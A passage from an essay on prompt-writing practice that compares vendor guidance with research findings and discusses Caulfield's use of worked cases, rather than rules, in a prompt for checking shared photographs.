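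Anthropic also advises telling Claude what to do rather than what not to do, whereas Google says users can do either. In Huang and colleagues' coding tasks, models broke prohibitions slightly less often than demands, which supports Google's advice. Anthropic's improved version of the rule about ellipses is still phrased as a prohibition.

Anthropic and Google both recommend putting long documents before the question. Anthropic says this improves performance across all its models but gives no figures. Anthropic also recommends keeping project files short and filling them mainly with pitfalls that an agent couldn't easily discover. This advice is better supported. It fits both experiments with such files, including the warning about slow tests, although the evidence is stronger for saving money than for solving more tasks.

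### Worked reasoning in place of rules

Some practitioners have gone further and replaced most of their rules with worked cases. Caulfield (2026), in *The “Model Library” Approach to Prompting*, describes a prompt for checking photographs that people share online. Caulfield had earlier developed a method for evaluating online claims, and the prompt builds on it with four questions:

1. What do people think the photograph is, and what do they think it shows about the world?
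2. What is it really, who made it, and why?
3. Does it still show what people think once they know the full story?
4. How does it fit with everything else known about the issue?

Caulfield's worked example is a news photograph of Usha Vance, the wife of the US vice president, without a wedding ring. Someone had posted it and asked whether something was wrong in the marriage. The photograph is real, but it comes from a ceremony the couple attended together, and both had already explained that she often leaves the ring off. Other evidence, such as their continued joint appearances, also contradicts the rumour.

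Caulfield expects a prompt that asks for one bullet point per question to fail, because models fill in such a form mechanically, even when a question no longer matters. If a photograph is entirely AI-generated, for instance, there may be little point in asking what it shows about the world. And a model told to end with the evidence for or against a claim will often present two sides, which misleads readers when nearly all the evidence points one way.

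In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) describes Caulfield's alternative as giving the model examples of the reasoning expected of it instead of instructions. Downes thinks people also learn by recognising typical patterns, because nobody could give them enough rules to cover every situation.

Worked cases suit this job because the right answer depends on how much weight each question deserves, and a rule for that would be hard to write. But Caulfield argues from experience with prompts for AI products, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the cases and how much from the four questions behind them, which are themselves a kind of instruction. Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning models can copy steps that don't suit the new problem, so worked cases could cause errors. If every photograph in the library turns out to be misleading, a model may learn to debunk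 whatever it sees, so the library should include some that show what people think they show.
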